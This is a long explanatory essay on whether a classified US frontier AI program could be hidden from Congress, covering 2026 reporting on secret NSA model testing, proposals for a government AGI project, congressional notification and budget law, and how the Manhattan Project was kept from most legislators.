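# Could a classified frontier AI program be hidden from legislators?

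## What would be hidden, and from whom

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day and the computing needed to train and run them. In the United States, private companies build nearly all of it. In a classified frontier AI program, the government would build, run or direct such models under secrecy rules that forbid the people involved to discuss the work. Governments have hidden big technical projects before. The United States made the first atomic bombs in the Manhattan Project without telling most of Congress, and for some thirty years it flew spy satellites through the National Reconnaissance Office, an agency whose existence it did not admit.

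A secret program should be hard to hide from Congress, because Congress approves the money and federal law requires the executive branch to tell at least some of its members about secret programs. Could a president still run a frontier AI program without Congress knowing, or a prime minister run one without parliament knowing?

Events in 2026 have made this a practical question. By August 1 the White House had finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models, but it would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen them or when companies would use them (Constantin 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September, but the administration then declined to produce the key documents (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses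 to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own, has a leading part in the testing. Its deputy director wants access to "all" AI models but did not say which companies take part (DiMolfetta 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). In December, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei 2026) compared the agency's dealings with the AI companies to "a secret regulatory regime". The administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models under this arrangement, according to *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* (Constantin 2026).

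Reporters know that these arrangements exist. They don't know the terms, and a legislator can be ignorant in either way.

### Proposals for a government project

The idea of a state-run AI project predates the testing framework. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *The Project* (2024), a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, that "some form of government AGI project" would exist by 2027 or 2028. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system at least as good as people at every kind of mental work. Aschenbrenner expected a few hundred researchers to move to a secure location. He thought a joint venture among AI companies, cloud providers and the Defense Department was more likely than outright nationalization, and expected the companies to join more or less voluntarily.

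In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which Congress chartered, advised Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI before anyone else. This was the first recommendation in the USCC's *2024 Executive Summary*. The Commission wanted Congress to give the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies. It also wanted AI supplies to have a "DX" rating, the government's highest priority for defense orders. Commissioner Michael Kuiken argued that if China reached AGI first, the United States would be at "a perpetual strategic disadvantage", The Washington Times (2024) reported. By February 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright was calling the AI race "Manhattan Project 2", a phrase that Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, cites as a sign of how dominant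 the nuclear analogy has become.

The most detailed plan is *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), by Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, who spent a year on the subject and interviewed more than 100 specialists. They called for a new gigawatt-scale data center (roughly the electricity use of a million US homes), far from cities, with vetted contractors. They thought the Department of Energy would most likely oversee the project and wanted the AI companies to do the technical work.

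None of these authors proposes hiding the project from Congress. The USCC's plan begins with an act of Congress. Aschenbrenner thought Congress would probably have to take part because the project would involve trillions of dollars and need checks and balances. In a footnote he noted that Congress had not known about the Manhattan Project and wrote, "We probably shouldn't repeat that here." He would have the Senate confirm the project's key officials. The Harrises wrote that any major government funding would need Congress's support. They also wrote that the project's energy use would reveal it to foreign adversaries anyway, and that everyone they spoke to agreed on this point.

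Still, their plans would make secrecy easier later on. The Harrises wanted "no-year" money, which an agency can keep until it is spent, and they admitted that Congress gives up some of its power over a budget by granting it. Multiyear contracts have a similar effect. Once Congress has approved either, it has fewer fixed occasions to ask what it is paying for. The Harrises also listed Freedom of Information requests and "leaky municipal record-keeping" as threats to the project's security, and these are among the first sources a curious legislator's staff would use.

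Matt Chessen, a former diplomat, and Craig Martell, the Defense Department's first Chief Digital and AI Officer, made the case against secrecy in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (2025). They argued that the Apollo program is a better model than the Manhattan Project. Both took about 0.4% of US economic output a year, which would be some $100 billion today, but Apollo was civilian and public. Their main concern is trust. By their count, nuclear power has killed 11 people in the United States in 70 years, yet the public turned against it, partly because of its association with the bomb. They expect a secret, militarized AI project to turn the public against AI in the same way, and to concentrate power in few hands. They also doubt that secrecy would achieve much, because the underlying methods have been spreading around the world since 2017 and China is good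 at the giant construction projects that such a race would involve.

This is a strong argument about what citizens will accept but a weaker one about legislators, because Chessen and Martell treat all secrecy as the same. A project can be secret from the public while a dozen committee members read its accounts every year. The advocates also have a real reason for secrecy. The Harrises believe that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American lab.

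### What forecasters expected

Whether a government-led project will happen at all is very uncertain. For *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development* (2025), Bill Anderson-Samways and Oscar Delaney gathered six professional forecasters and five specialists in US AI policy for a three-hour online workshop. The group estimated the chance that a project led by the US government would produce the first AI system able to speed up AI research tenfold, assuming that system appears in the United States by the end of 2035. The eleven made estimates alone, read one another's reasons, looked at data on 35 past American innovations, discussed them and estimated again.

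The average of their median answers was 34%, with an average 90% interval of 11% to 61%. The policy specialists were at 40% and the forecasters at 28%. The 34% broke down by form:

- a government-led consortium of several labs, 14%
- a single private contractor, 9%
- a government laboratory, 4%
- a company that the government nationalizes partway through, 4%
- a company that the government legally compels to build the system, 3%

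If a government-led project built the system, participants put the chance that the military or an intelligence agency would control it at 46% on average. Multiplying the two averages gives about a one-in-six chance of a project under military or intelligence control. The chance of a secret project is a separate question, because a civilian agency could also run one. The Department of Energy, the obvious civilian home, has guarded nuclear weapons secrets for decades.

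Anderson-Samways and Delaney, who collected these estimates, advise caution in using them. Participants hardly changed their estimates after discussion. The historical data, with each category of past innovation weighted equally, pointed to 59%, while a similar question on the public forecasting site Metaculus stood at 13%. One of the reasons behind the estimates is also dated. Participants thought nationalization less likely because the political climate was against it, but by June 2026 President Trump was talking to reporters about a public "partnership" in the AI companies, an idea close to one of Senator Bernie Sanders's, according to *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

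The group in the exercise thought a consortium was the most likely form, and one participant explained that it might need no government money, only coordination. If that is right, a consortium could bypass the budget, which is Congress's main source of knowledge.

The other is the definition, which counted a project as government-led only if the government both decided when to start and stop developing the model and acquired the result. It would exclude a case where the White House receives a daily report on a company's training run and may halt it but never does, and the company releases the model as it likes. It would also exclude a law that makes a company hand over a copy of a finished model. So the 34% leaves out the lighter arrangements, which are closest to the events of 2026.

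### Three kinds of program

A **government-built site** is a dedicated AI data center that the state pays for and owns. For example, the Department of Energy might fence off empty land in the Midwest, where a contractor builds halls for a gigawatt of computing, a utility runs new transmission lines, and two hundred researchers on leave from AI companies move into housing nearby. Most people think of this when they hear "Manhattan Project for AI", although a government laboratory and a nationalized company together accounted for only 8 of the workshop's 34 points.

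With **rented classified computing**, secret work runs on a share of a company's existing data centers. An intelligence agency might lease one locked hall on a campus of ten, bring in its own cleared engineers and adapt a commercial model to its intercepted communications. The campus's power bill would barely change, and the agency's payments would fall under a general contract for cloud services. The agency would attract less attention at home but accept a greater risk of Chinese spying. The Harrises knew of several teams studying whether anyone could retrofit an existing data center to withstand the best foreign spies, and the teams' preliminary answer was no.

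**Secret access to a company model** needs no construction and perhaps no lease. Officials could test a finished but unreleased model, find that it can do something alarming, and ask the company to hold it back while their agency goes on using it. The company's staff would sign nondisclosure agreements, and the government's only visible costs would be a few salaries. Parts of this have already happened publicly. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, according to the two companies, unreleased models found the cryptographic weaknesses behind an NSA warning in December 2026, and that the companies will not publish their methods. There is no public evidence that the government has taken such a model for its own secret use.

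### Four things to conceal

The most basic thing to hide is a program's existence. If the Harrises' interviewees are right about the energy use, a government-built site would be very hard to hide from foreign adversaries, who have satellites and analysts assigned to the job. A member of the House has neither, so the Chinese government could know about a site before anyone explained it to Congress.

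A data center's purpose is easier to hide than the building itself. The building looks the same whether it is used to train a weapons-design model or serve video. In the early 1990s, the National Reconnaissance Office built its headquarters in plain view in suburban Virginia while the government kept the owner secret.

The model's *capability*, or what it can do, could also be hidden. A legislator may know the program's address, budget and stated mission without knowing that last month's version learned to break into banks' computer systems. The executive branch may not know either. The Harrises heard from dozens of people in government and the labs that company policy teams filter what officials learn and keep them away from the researchers. By the time a finding reaches a committee, it may have passed through two organizations that each have reasons to soften it.

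The last is the *terms of government control*: who may start or stop training, who decides on release, and what the company gave up and got in return. The testing framework is secret in this sense. Physical evidence such as fences or power lines doesn't reveal these terms, because they consist of a document and some phone calls.

Officials could hide a program's existence from legislators or hide only what its model can do, and the two do different harm. Legislators who know the program exists can demand a briefing, call witnesses or try to cut its funding. If they don't know what the model can do, they still have these powers but may see no reason to use them.

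### Who would know

The US government sorts secrets into three levels by the harm that officials expect from a leak: Confidential for damage to national security, Secret for serious damage and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. Some secrets have further restrictions. Intelligence sources and methods go into compartments, which people may discuss only in specially secured rooms, and a *special access program* restricts access beyond the normal rules for its secrecy level. A clearance is an official finding, after a background investigation, that a person is fit to see secrets up to a given level, but the holder must also have a "need to know" to see a particular file. Members of Congress have access by virtue of their office, without a background investigation, though in practice the executive branch still decides much of what it shows to whom. Their staff do need clearances. A senator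 can therefore be briefed on a secret training run and have no aide with whom she may lawfully discuss it, which is a serious handicap on such a technical subject.

"Hidden from Congress" can accordingly mean several things, depending on the widest circle of people who know.

| Widest circle that knows | What it means |
|---|---|
| The public | An open program, such as Apollo |
| Most members of Congress | The public does not know, but ordinary members do, or can read about it in a secure room |
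| The relevant committees | Members of the armed services, intelligence or appropriations committees receive the briefings and the figures |
| The Gang of Eight | Only the party leaders of both chambers and the top member from each party on both intelligence committees know |
| Nobody in Congress | Knowledge stops at the executive branch and its contractors |

The government routinely and lawfully keeps programs secret from the public, and this secrecy covers tens of billions of dollars of intelligence spending every year. Hiding a program from everyone in Congress would in most cases break the reporting laws. The hard cases are in between, where the government can truthfully say that it informed Congress even though more than 500 of the 535 voting members have not been told.

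One program can also belong in several rows. In the example of the locked hall on the rented campus, the appropriations committees might know that an agency buys classified cloud services, and the Gang of Eight might know that the agency is adapting a frontier model to intercepted communications. If the engineers then discover that the model can also defeat a widely used cipher, and their superiors decide to wait for the next scheduled briefing, nobody in Congress will know the most important fact about the program until then, even though the earlier briefings were truthful.

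## How Congress is told about secret programs

A president who wanted to hide a frontier AI program from every legislator would have to get past both the yearly budget process and the laws that require notifying Congress, some of which apply before a program starts.

### One budget year

Suppose an intelligence agency is adapting a commercial model to its intercepted communications in a locked hall on a company's campus. The agency requests money under the National Intelligence Program, the part of the intelligence budget that supports national leaders. The Director of National Intelligence assembles that program's budget, while the Pentagon runs a separate Military Intelligence Program for commanders. The president sends the request to Congress with the annual budget in January or February, according to *Intelligence Spending*, a paper by the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service.

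Each agency describes its programs to Congress and defends their cost in classified volumes called *congressional budget justification books*. The Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Budget Data* lists the redacted books that agencies have released, the newest of which covers fiscal 2016. It also lists a summary of the fiscal 2013 request that The Washington Post published in part. The summary's markings show that readers of the original needed a Top Secret clearance and separate approval for two compartments, and that no foreigner could see it.

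The House and Senate intelligence committees review the budget documents and authorize the spending. The appropriations committees provide the money, most of it inside the Defense Department's budget. Because so many committees are involved, each House defense committee has a member on the House intelligence committee, and each Senate defense committee has a member from each party on the Senate intelligence committee.

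Congress designed much of this concealment itself. In 1949 it let other agencies transfer money to the CIA, and Representative Carl Vinson told the House that there was no other way to hide the cost of an efficient intelligence service. For years, a few members handled the CIA's budget. One of them, Senator Richard Russell, chaired both the Armed Services Committee and the subcommittee that funded defense. The Congressional Research Service notes that historians disagree about whether this group was a rubber stamp, because its members took a close interest in big surveillance systems and headquarters buildings. Most other members of Congress knew little, as senior appropriators intended.

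Today the committees record their decisions on secret programs in two documents. The *schedule of authorizations* is a table of funding amounts and staffing limits. The *classified annex* accompanies a bill or committee report and adds explanations and directions, such as requiring an agency to end one project or report on another by June.

A committee's schedule or annex has the force of law only if a statute adopts it. The intelligence authorization act for fiscal 1994 adopted its schedule by providing that the authorized amounts "are those specified in the classified Schedule of Authorizations". Once both chambers had passed the act and the president had signed it, the secret amounts bound the agencies just as published ones would have. Under the same section, the schedule went to the appropriations committees. Directions in an annex that no statute adopts carry less legal weight, but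 agencies have good reason to follow them because the same members decide next year's funding.

Dakota Rudesill, a law professor at Ohio State University, examined this practice in *Coming to Terms with Secret Law* (2015). He accepted that secret legislation may sometimes be necessary but wanted public law to prevail wherever the two conflict.

Every member of Congress can vote on whether to approve the locked hall, though few will know that it exists. A House member outside the committee can ask to read the annex in a secure room after signing an oath of secrecy. House members' personal aides have generally been unable to get access to compartmented intelligence, so the member reads a technical document alone. The committees' cleared staff can help, but they work for the chair and the ranking member (the senior member from the minority party).

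### Money for one purpose, spent on another

Under federal law, an intelligence agency may spend appropriated money on an intelligence activity only if Congress "specifically authorized" it (U.S. Code, title 50, section 3094). Normally, this means the agency named the activity and the amount in a formal request, and Congress both authorized and appropriated the money. Congress can also add an activity that nobody requested.

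The Congressional Record's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1994* (1993) explains this route and two other lawful ones. The CIA can draw on a contingency reserve after telling the committees. An agency can also move money that Congress approved for something else, which officials call *reprogramming*. The new activity must have a higher priority, and the agency must notify the intelligence and appropriations committees.

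Until 2010, an agency could reprogram funds only if it showed that the need arose from unforeseen requirements. The U.S. Code now allows reprogramming to meet an "emergent need", improve a program's effectiveness or increase efficiency. Almost any AI project could meet that test. The agency must still notify the committees, and no agency may spend money on an activity for which Congress has denied funds.

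The rule's weakness is the word "activity", because the statute doesn't define how finely an agency must divide its request. If an agency requested $2 billion in its justification book for "cloud services and advanced analysis" and spent half of it adapting a frontier model, its lawyers could argue that Congress had authorized that spending. The committees would have approved the program without recognizing it. The section also doesn't prevent one agency from paying another for services under a separate law, which would matter if an Energy Department laboratory supplied the computing.

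This rule does not cover a company's own spending. If a company pays to train a model and lets officials use it for free, the agency may need to request money only for salaries and travel.

### Notice before a program starts

Congress can learn of a secret program from a required notice before it sees the budget. Under title 10, section 119 of the U.S. Code, the Defense Department may not start a special access program until it has notified the armed services and appropriations committees of both chambers and 30 days have passed. The committees can't veto the program during the wait, but they can question officials and prepare to cut off its funding.

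The same section required annual reports on each program's milestones, past costs and estimated future costs. For a new program, the secretary of defense also had to justify the extra secrecy and name any similar projects. The duty to submit these annual reports ended on December 31, 2021, according to an editorial note in the U.S. Code, but the notice and waiting requirements have no such end date.

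A *waived special access program* is one for which the secretary has used his power to leave information out of these reports. He must decide case by case that including it would harm national security, and he must give the missing information and his reasons to the chair and ranking member of each defense committee. That is eight people, or up to twelve with the leaders of the two appropriations subcommittees on defense, and none of them has to be in the Gang of Eight. The waiver doesn't cancel the 30-day notice, but the Pentagon has usually given notice of waived programs orally and only to those leaders, although the committees have more than 150 members.

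The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that maintains the nuclear arsenal, has nearly the same duties as the Pentagon under the U.S. Code's *Congressional oversight of special access programs*. Its administrator can also waive the notice and the 30-day wait. The chairs and ranking members must still get the information, but the statute sets no deadline. This waiver could matter more for AI than the Pentagon's, because the weapons laboratories already own some of the government's largest computers and the Energy Department is the favored host for a government-built site.

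Elsewhere in government, the U.S. Code requires a department that runs special access programs to notify the party leaders and all the committees with jurisdiction over it. Those committees get the information even if the department waives a written report.

In 2022, Congress added *Congressional oversight of sensitive programs not covered by other provisions of law* to the U.S. Code. It covers any "similar sensitive program" in offices that the other rules don't cover, including one that the president orders. Officials must notify the four party leaders, wait 30 days and brief those leaders before spending anything on such a program.

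Intelligence agencies call their special access programs *controlled access programs*. Some are *unacknowledged*, meaning that only people with access may know they exist, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlled Access Programs of the Intelligence Community* (2022). Under the U.S. Code's *Congressional oversight of controlled access programs*, agencies must still notify the intelligence and appropriations committees and the party leaders before creating any controlled access program, compartment or subcompartment. The Director of National Intelligence must also brief these members on every program at least twice a year.

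A 2024 amendment forbids agencies to spend National Intelligence Program money on a new compartment before notifying Congress. Another bars them from moving a "capability" out of a program that Congress knows about without notice, with exceptions for urgent counterintelligence problems and reorganizations. For example, if engineers on such a program found that their AI model could break a cipher, their superiors could not ordinarily move that ability into a new, smaller compartment without first telling Congress.

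| Where the program is | Who must get notice before it starts | Required wait | What officials can waive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Department | Armed services and appropriations committees | 30 days | Details in reports, which then go to committee leaders |
| National Nuclear Security Administration | Armed services and appropriations committees | 30 days | Details in reports, and also the notice and the wait |
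| Other departments with special access programs | Party leaders and committees with jurisdiction | 30 days | Details in reports, though the same members still receive them |
| Offices that the other rules miss, such as a White House office | Four party leaders | 30 days, and a briefing before spending | Nothing stated |
| Intelligence agencies | Intelligence and appropriations committees, and party leaders | None, but no spending before notice | Nothing stated for a new program |

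All these duties depend on the extra secrecy around a program, so even a very important project under ordinary Top Secret rules may trigger none of them. Congress has tried to stop officials from using milder labels to avoid notifying it. Programs under the Pentagon's lesser restrictions, called alternative compensatory control measures, also require notice and a 30-day wait, except in emergencies. The U.S. Code forbids the secretary of defense and the Director of National Intelligence from limiting the defense committees' access to classified programs within the committees' jurisdiction.

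### Intelligence activities and covert action

The U.S. Code's *General congressional oversight provisions* also require the president to keep the intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, including any "significant anticipated intelligence activity". This duty applies however a program is labeled. The president doesn't need the committees' approval, but the law doesn't let officials withhold information from them merely because it is classified.

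The U.S. Code's *Reporting of intelligence activities other than covert actions* requires agencies to inform the committees only "to the extent consistent with due regard" for protecting sensitive sources, methods and other exceptionally sensitive matters. An agency that wants to tell fewer people can cite this phrase, and a committee can respond by citing the ban on withholding information.

The agencies decide what counts as significant. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Congressional Notification*, a directive to all intelligence agencies, gives examples, including activities likely to have a major impact on national security, new ways of collecting intelligence that differ sharply from earlier ones, significant work that the president specifically orders, and large purchases of concern to Congress. Under the directive, agencies should notify Congress in doubtful cases.

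The head of each agency decides whether an activity is reportable, and written notice is due within 14 days of a "final determination" that it is. The determination itself has no deadline. The NSA gives this notice in a letter from its director or its head of legislative affairs to the intelligence and appropriations committees, according to an internal explanation in The Intercept's *Snowden Archive*.

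*Covert action* has stricter rules. The U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* defines it as government activity to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad while hiding the US role. The president must first sign a written *finding* that the action supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. If there is no time for that, the president must record the decision and write the finding within 48 hours. A finding can't approve an action after the fact. It must name the agencies taking a significant part and state whether outside parties, such as a company that isn't a government contractor, will also do so.

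The intelligence committees normally receive the president's finding authorizing a covert action before the action begins. In "extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests", the president can report it only to the Gang of Eight. This option dates from a 1980 law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications*. The president must explain the restriction in writing, and every 180 days must either give the full committees access to the finding or explain in writing why access is still restricted. The other committee members must be told that a restricted finding exists and receive a general description of it.

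The president can also act first and tell the committees later. The U.S. Code then requires him to inform them "in a timely fashion" and explain the delay, but it does not specify a number of days. In 1986 the Reagan administration kept its arms sales to Iran from the committees for about ten months, and the Justice Department argued that the president had very wide discretion to decide what "timely" meant. The current rules on findings, which Congress wrote in 1991, still use the word "timely."

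### Does training a model require notice?

Training a model is not by itself a covert action, because a data center in Virginia doesn't influence conditions abroad. The definition of covert action also excludes traditional military activities and activities whose primary purpose is to acquire intelligence. If officials used the model to run a secret propaganda campaign in another country, that would be covert action.

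Once a president has approved a covert operation in a finding, he must also report any "significant undertaking" under that finding. In deciding what is significant, he must consider whether the work needs significant funds or expanded authority for research and development. If the CIA built a large model specifically for an approved covert operation, training it could require a separate notice.

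An intelligence agency's own model would more likely be treated as a significant anticipated intelligence activity. An agency that trained a frontier model on intercepted communications would be making a major purchase, adopting a new technique, and perhaps following a presidential order, so its director would struggle to justify not telling Congress under the directive. Buying a commercial chatbot to summarize reports would probably count as routine.

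Discoveries are harder to categorize. The directive asks agencies, as a matter of policy, to give written notice of "substantial changes in the capabilities" of intelligence operations. A model that suddenly breaks a widely used cipher seems to qualify once the agency puts it to use, so the agency shouldn't wait for the next scheduled briefing to report it. But the agency's head could spend weeks having the result checked before making a final determination, and the 14-day notice period starts only after that.

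A military or nuclear laboratory could treat the same training run as ordinary research. If the laboratory used normal classification, no rule in the table would require notice before the run began, although a government-built site would cost so much that the committees should see it in the budget. If officials put the run in a special access program, the 30-day rule would apply, subject to the nuclear agency's waiver.

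These rules work worst when an agency has secret access to a company's model. A White House lawyer could say that a nondisclosure agreement and some test results don't amount to a "program". A committee's lawyer could reply that the 2022 catch-all covers any "similar sensitive program". The statute doesn't spell out the limits of that phrase. The intelligence committees can demand material in an agency's "custody or control", so an agency that leaves the test results on the company's computers has less to hand over.

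Current notice rules set no threshold for AI, either in computing power or in capability. By contrast, an intelligence agency's transfer of defense equipment worth more than $1 million to an outside recipient generally counts as a significant activity that must be reported to the committees. AI provisions in recent defense acts have asked mainly for plans and policies. The defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, for example, ordered the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on the future of AI, including artificial general intelligence, and to report to the defense committees by early 2027. That report could describe official thinking on advanced models without revealing whether the Pentagon is training one.

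### When only a few members know

Congress may be unable to do much even when it is lawfully notified of a secret program. In July 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, attended a restricted briefing on the NSA's warrantless surveillance program. He then sent Vice President Dick Cheney a handwritten letter saying that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and felt unable to evaluate the program fully because he couldn't consult staff or counsel. The public learned of the program from The New York Times in December 2005.

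Critics of restricted notice argue that a member who can't tell colleagues about a program can't easily assemble a majority to stop it, while the administration can later say that Congress knew. A frontier model would make this worse, because the member would also have to judge whether the model had been tested well.

Defenders of restricted notice argue that telling fewer people reduces the risk of leaks, and that presidents might otherwise not tell Congress about a program at all. They also argue that the Constitution gives the president, as commander in chief, control over national security secrets. George W. Bush made this argument against the 30-day rule. In statements on signing defense spending bills, he wrote that he might have to set up special access programs sooner than the rule allowed, especially in wartime. A president who takes this view can break the notice rules while maintaining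 that he has obeyed the law.

The risk of leaks is a good reason to tell few people, but a weaker reason to leave out those who understand the subject, since two cleared specialists for each committee would add few potential leakers. The eight leaders do have some power. They can object to the president in person, and the chairs of the intelligence committees help write the secret schedule that sets the program's budget.

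Restricted notice has the fewest safeguards for sensitive intelligence work other than covert action, the category an AI program is most likely to fall into. The requirements for written reasons, a 180-day review and a general description for other members apply only to covert actions. For other sensitive work, administrations have followed a custom of telling only the Gang of Eight or the "Gang of Four", the top two members of each intelligence committee. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2023), no statute requires or regulates Gang of Four briefings, and the committees have reportedly accepted them. Observers described older briefings of this kind as oral and often cursory, with at most one or two senior aides present. An agency training a model could therefore follow this custom without facing any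 of the deadlines that apply to covert actions.

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia and a former White House lawyer, explains in *The Double Black Box* (2025) that secrecy already hides national security work from most outsiders, and that AI systems add a second layer because even their operators may not understand how they reach their results. She has suggested adapting the covert action law to the riskiest national security uses of AI, so that the president would have to approve them and report them to Congress. This would give an AI program the written record that the Gang of Four custom lacks. It would work best for uses that officials recognize in advance as dangerous, and less well for a model whose most dangerous ability appears during testing, after the president has signed.

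## How the Manhattan Project was kept from most of Congress

None of today's rules for notifying Congress existed in 1942, when the US Army took over the effort to build an atomic bomb, so President Franklin Roosevelt could choose how many legislators to tell, if any. Aschenbrenner's remark that Congress did not know about the Manhattan Project is nearly right. Congress approved the money, and in 1944 seven of its 531 members learned what it was for. Members of two House subcommittees also heard in closed session that a very expensive secret project existed. Most other members had heard only rumors.

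### Finding the money

Roosevelt said in October 1941 that he would find money for the bomb, and he approved the project in January 1942, according to the National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project*. The engineer Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime science agency, oversaw the early research. In 1942 he arranged for the Army to take over, partly for secrecy and partly because its Corps of Engineers knew how to build large factories.

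At the end of that year, Bush told Roosevelt that moving from research to an actual weapon would cost about $400 million. He wrote that defending the request before an appropriations committee would be "ruinous to the essential secrecy", and recommended that Roosevelt ask Congress for $315 million to spend at his own discretion. *Origins of the Nuclear Black Budget* (Wellerstein, 2011) quotes the letter and adds that Bush also feared no committee would believe the bomb was more than science fiction. Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, thinks officials kept the bomb from Congress because they wanted to keep it from Germany and thought Congress leaked.

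The Army paid for the project from two broad headings in its own budget: the appropriation for the Corps of Engineers and "Expediting Production", a general fund, supervised by Under Secretary of War Robert Patterson, for speeding up the output of military equipment. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, held that nobody, including members of Congress, should learn its secrets merely because of rank or office. According to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, a government history, he could keep to that rule only while the project was funded with money the War Department already had.

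The project soon cost far more than Bush had expected. It spent $16 million in 1942, $345 million in 1943 and $939 million in 1944, according to monthly figures from an official history, which a reader posted in a comment on Wellerstein's *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (2013). By the end of January 1944 it had spent about $430 million, more than Bush's total estimate, and the administration had not yet briefed the leaders of either chamber.

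### Seven leaders

Project officials calculated that they would need at least $600 million for fiscal 1945, which was too much to keep hiding without help. Roosevelt told them to brief the leaders of both parties.

On February 18, 1944, Secretary of War Henry Stimson, Bush and General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, met with House Speaker Sam Rayburn, Majority Leader John McCormack and Minority Leader Joseph Martin in Rayburn's office. Stimson went through the project's history and cost, Bush explained the science and how destructive the bomb was likely to be, and Marshall described its place in Allied strategy. The three congressmen promised their full support and agreed to steer the money through committee without revealing its purpose.

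In June, Stimson and Bush repeated the briefing for four senators: Majority Leader Alben Barkley, Minority Leader Wallace White, and Elmer Thomas and Styles Bridges, the top Democrat and Republican on the subcommittee that funded the military. The senators promised to keep silent and to prevent public discussion. Thomas later wrote that he had never heard of fission before the meeting, according to New York Times congressional reporter Catie Edmondson. She said in a 2024 Statecraft interview, *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, that one senator was invited by telephone an hour beforehand, with instructions not to tell even his staff where he was going.

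Congress then approved the money, which Edmondson puts at $800 million, under "Expediting Production". She searched the record of the floor debates in both chambers and found nobody who questioned it. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *How Not To Do History, by The New York Times* (2024) reported that Barton Bernstein, an emeritus professor at Stanford, had criticized her Times article on the subject for errors and for presenting long-known facts as discoveries. The official histories are therefore safer sources for names, dates and amounts, but her account of the floor debates fits what the leaders had promised.

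Soviet officials knew more about the Manhattan Project than Sam Rayburn, the Speaker of the House. By February 1943, a year before Rayburn was briefed, American counterintelligence agents knew that the Soviets were obtaining information about the project's laboratory in Berkeley, California. The agents found no Axis spying on the project.

### Members who asked questions

Senator Harry Truman chaired a committee that looked for waste in war spending. It decided to visit the Army's site near Pasco, Washington, where contractors were building the Hanford plutonium works. The War Department refused, and its secretary, Henry Stimson, in effect asked Truman to trust him.

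In late 1943 a Washington Post columnist wrote that the Truman Committee was about to investigate a half-billion-dollar project in Washington state. A Spokane newspaper and the wire services picked up the story before the Office of Censorship, which oversaw wartime news, got it withdrawn. According to a biography that Wellerstein cites, Truman got some idea of the project's goal and told a constituent about it. Wellerstein thinks this may have justified Vannevar Bush's fear of leaks.

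Representative Albert Engel, a Michigan Republican on the Appropriations Committee, was harder to deter. He paid for his own trips to military sites to look for wasteful spending, and he became suspicious of Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where the Army was enriching uranium, because officials would not let him in. The War Department talked him out of a visit in late 1943.

The War Department had more trouble with Engel in February 1945, as Patterson told Stimson in *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (1945). Patterson had just asked another House subcommittee for permission to move more Army money into "Expediting Production". In a closed session, he said the project was vital to winning the war and had cost $1.2 billion so far, and he declined to answer several other questions. The subcommittee did not object, but Engel was angry when he heard about the refusals.

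On February 24 Patterson and Groves met Engel and two other Republican appropriators, John Taber and Richard Wigglesworth. Patterson told them he did not know the nature of the project himself. Engel said he had a duty to find out what public money was buying and would demand an investigation unless he learned more. The House was due to debate the spending the following Wednesday. Taber and Wigglesworth suggested showing Engel a rough breakdown of the costs of land, roads, housing and factories, and Patterson recommended doing so because it would satisfy Engel "for the time being". Stimson and Taber then persuaded Engel not to object on the House floor, in return for a promise that he could visit some of the project's outlying installations.

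There is no sign that Engel knew the project was building a bomb. He could still put pressure on the War Department because he sat on the committee that funded the project and was willing to complain in a public debate, which the department badly wanted to avoid.

By then the secrecy was getting harder to maintain. Patterson warned Stimson of "a growing restlessness and impatience among Members of Congress", who could get no official information about a project of that size. The project employed 120,000 people and was struggling to recruit more, and constituents told members stories of waste and expensive housing. Stimson and Groves concluded that more members would demand information, and they went to Oak Ridge on April 10 to prepare "for future trouble with Congressmen".

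Roosevelt died two days later, and Truman, whose own committee the War Department had turned away, agreed to let legislators in. In May Clarence Cannon, the chairman of the House Appropriations Committee, spent two days at Oak Ridge with George Mahon, J. Buell Snyder, Taber and Engel. They came home ready to support the next year's budget. Groves later wrote that they were so impressed that they asked whether he needed more money, although Edmondson warns that not all of Groves's stories should be taken at face value. A Senate group toured Hanford only after Japan surrendered.

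The War Department kept its secret by disclosing a little more each time someone important pressed for information. It first gave vague hints in closed sessions, then briefed seven leaders, and later offered a cost breakdown and a guided tour. Three months after the tour, Truman announced the bombing of Hiroshima. No one can know whether the arrangement would have lasted another budget year, but Patterson and Stimson evidently doubted it.

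### The size of the secret

The project had cost $1.89 billion by the end of 1945 and $2.19 billion by the end of 1946, according to Wellerstein's *The price of the Manhattan Project* (2013). In its peak year it took 1% of federal spending, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*. Over the whole war, the bomb accounted for about 0.7% of US spending. This small share helps explain why nobody noticed the project in the military budget.

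Oak Ridge received 63% of the money and Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, only 4%. Nearly three-quarters of the total went on building plants and other one-off costs. When Engel and his colleagues argued with Patterson about land, roads and housing, they were asking about much of the spending, but they would have learned almost nothing about the weapon from the answers.

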